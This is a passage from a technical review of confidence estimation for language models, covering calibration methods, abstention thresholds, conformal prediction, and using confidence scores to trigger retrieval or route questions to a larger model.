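Spline calibration, which Xiao, Patil and colleagues used, fits a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. It can correct an estimator that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Both are more flexible than Platt scaling, but they need enough labelled answers to avoid fitting noise.

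None of this can repair a poor ranking. AUROC depends only on comparisons between a correct answer's score $s^+$ and an incorrect answer's score $s^-$. For any strictly increasing function $g$,

$$g(s^+) > g(s^-) \iff s^+ > s^-,$$

and ties stay ties. Every comparison therefore has the same result after the correction, and AUROC cannot change. Isotonic regression can change it slightly because its flat steps create new ties. Fitting a separate correction for each subject can also change the AUROC of the combined data, since answers from different subjects may swap places, but the ranking within each subject stays the same.

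Applying a decreasing function to a probe's scores changes its AUROC, because it reverses their order. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The researchers had trained it on cases where the prompt asked the model to be dishonest, so true statements counted as violations. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.72, but knowing to reverse them requires labels from the new domain.

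### What a threshold does when the questions get harder

With calibrated estimates, choosing a threshold is straightforward. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $C$ and withholding an answer is worth 0. Answering then has a positive expected value when $p - (1-p)C > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{1+C}.$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.8. As long as the estimates are calibrated, the answers that pass will be correct at least 80% of the time on average. A change in the mix of questions can make the estimates miscalibrated, and then that guarantee no longer holds.

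If a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rule that lets through 83% of those questions and 20% of the others produces 498 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. About 14% of the model's answers are then wrong. On a harder subject, where the model can answer only 200 of 1,000 questions, the same rule produces 166 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, an error rate of about 49%.

| Answerable questions | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate |
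|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 498 | 80 | 14% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 166 | 160 | 49% |

The rule separates the two groups of questions equally well on both subjects, so AUROC would not reveal the higher error rate on the harder one. To keep the error rate at 14% on the harder subject while still passing 83% of the answerable questions, the rule could let through only 3.3% of the unanswerable ones. A stricter threshold would reduce errors but would usually withhold more correct answers.

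Azizian and colleagues tried to set a threshold that would work on a new task. They trained heads on six datasets and aimed to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. One method, conformal prediction, chooses the threshold from the scores of wrong answers in a separate calibration set. Its guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the calibration data. They also tested a version designed for multiple tasks.

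| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but the 80th percentile was still 47%. The version for multiple tasks was much safer, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. Even perfect control of the acceptance rate for wrong answers would not determine the error rate among the answers given. In the example above, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was 20% on both subjects.

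### Abstaining at a fixed error rate

Xiao, Patil and colleagues measured coverage, meaning how many questions a system could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. When the generalized correctness model judged Llama3-70B's answers, coverage was 30.0% higher than with Llama's own yes-or-no confidence and 10.8% higher than with a predictor trained only on Llama's record.

The first gain is large partly because Llama's untrained confidence was poor, with an AUROC of 0.584 compared with 0.849 for the generalized model. The second comparison better shows the benefit of learning from several models' records. Scoring each answer required an extra pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, which took about 0.125 seconds.

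### Deciding when to retrieve documents

Estimating confidence before answering can let a model skip a search when it already knows the answer. Jin and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, using their middle-layer probe to trigger a search when confidence was low. After a search, the model received either the best document or the best three.

| Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy, one document | Accuracy, three documents |
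|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 100% | 62.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.98 | 92.9% | 61.7% | 67.8% |
| 0.95 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 66.1% |

The probe avoided a modest 7% to 17% of the searches with no clear effect on accuracy, which changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. The researchers trained the probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its scores reflect a model that is right half the time, and the thresholds shouldn't be read as real probabilities of success.

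Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence for the same decision with Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on TriviaQA. They found a threshold that reduced retrieval without losing accuracy. They identified it from the curve of results, so a new application would need labelled questions to find its own threshold.

A system can also use an estimate made after the answer to decide whether to search for more information. Liu and colleagues built such a system, PGIR, on their BEATRICE detector. Qwen3.5-9B first answers from memory, and the system accepts the answer if its calibrated probability of being correct is at least 0.6. Otherwise it retrieves three passages, lets the model answer again and scores the new answer. It repeats this for up to four rounds and, if no answer reaches 0.6, returns the one with the highest score.

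When asked which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, the model first answered "Moonstone", which the detector scored at 0.57. With retrieved text, it correctly answered "Diamond", which scored 0.90. Retrieval failed on a question about which vegetable has varieties called Arctic King, Saladin and Tom Thumb. The correct answer was lettuce, but the model answered "Onions" and then "Cauliflower", and the detector gave both low scores (0.26 and 0.01).

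The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over six datasets. Probing-RAG also uses hidden states to control retrieval, while SeaKR measures uncertainty by sampling repeatedly.

| System | Exact match | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 23.9% | 1.00 |
| Always retrieve once | 37.0% | 1.00 |
| SeaKR | 34.6% | 13.63 |
| Probing-RAG | 37.7% | 2.56 |
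| PGIR | 40.8% | 3.56 |

PGIR gained 3.8 percentage points over retrieving once, but generated about three and a half times as many answers. None of the other systems uses PGIR's retrieval loop with a different way of choosing among the answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the detector and how much from the extra attempts.

The benefit carried over to some new datasets without retraining the detector. Exact match was higher than with a single retrieval on PopQA (48.9% versus 44.7%) and Natural Questions (42.0% versus 37.1%), but barely changed on TriviaQA (75.8% versus 75.7%). With Gemma 4 as the underlying model, a retrained detector and a retuned threshold, the six-dataset average rose from 26.1% to 31.9%.

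### Passing questions to a larger model

Chen and colleagues also used Phi-3's confidence to decide when to pass a TriviaQA question to Llama-3.1-8B. At some thresholds, the combined system used the larger model less often without losing accuracy. As with retrieval, they found the best threshold from the results, which cover only one pair of models on one dataset.

Low confidence in the smaller model is not by itself a good reason to use a larger one, because both may fail. Suppose the smaller model can answer 500 of 1,000 questions, the larger one can answer 600, and they are both right or both wrong on 800. A router that relied only on a perfect estimate of the smaller model's success would send its 500 failures to the larger model, which would answer 150 correctly and fail on the other 350. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router avoids some of these wasted calls by estimating each model's chance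 of success separately and weighing it against the cost.
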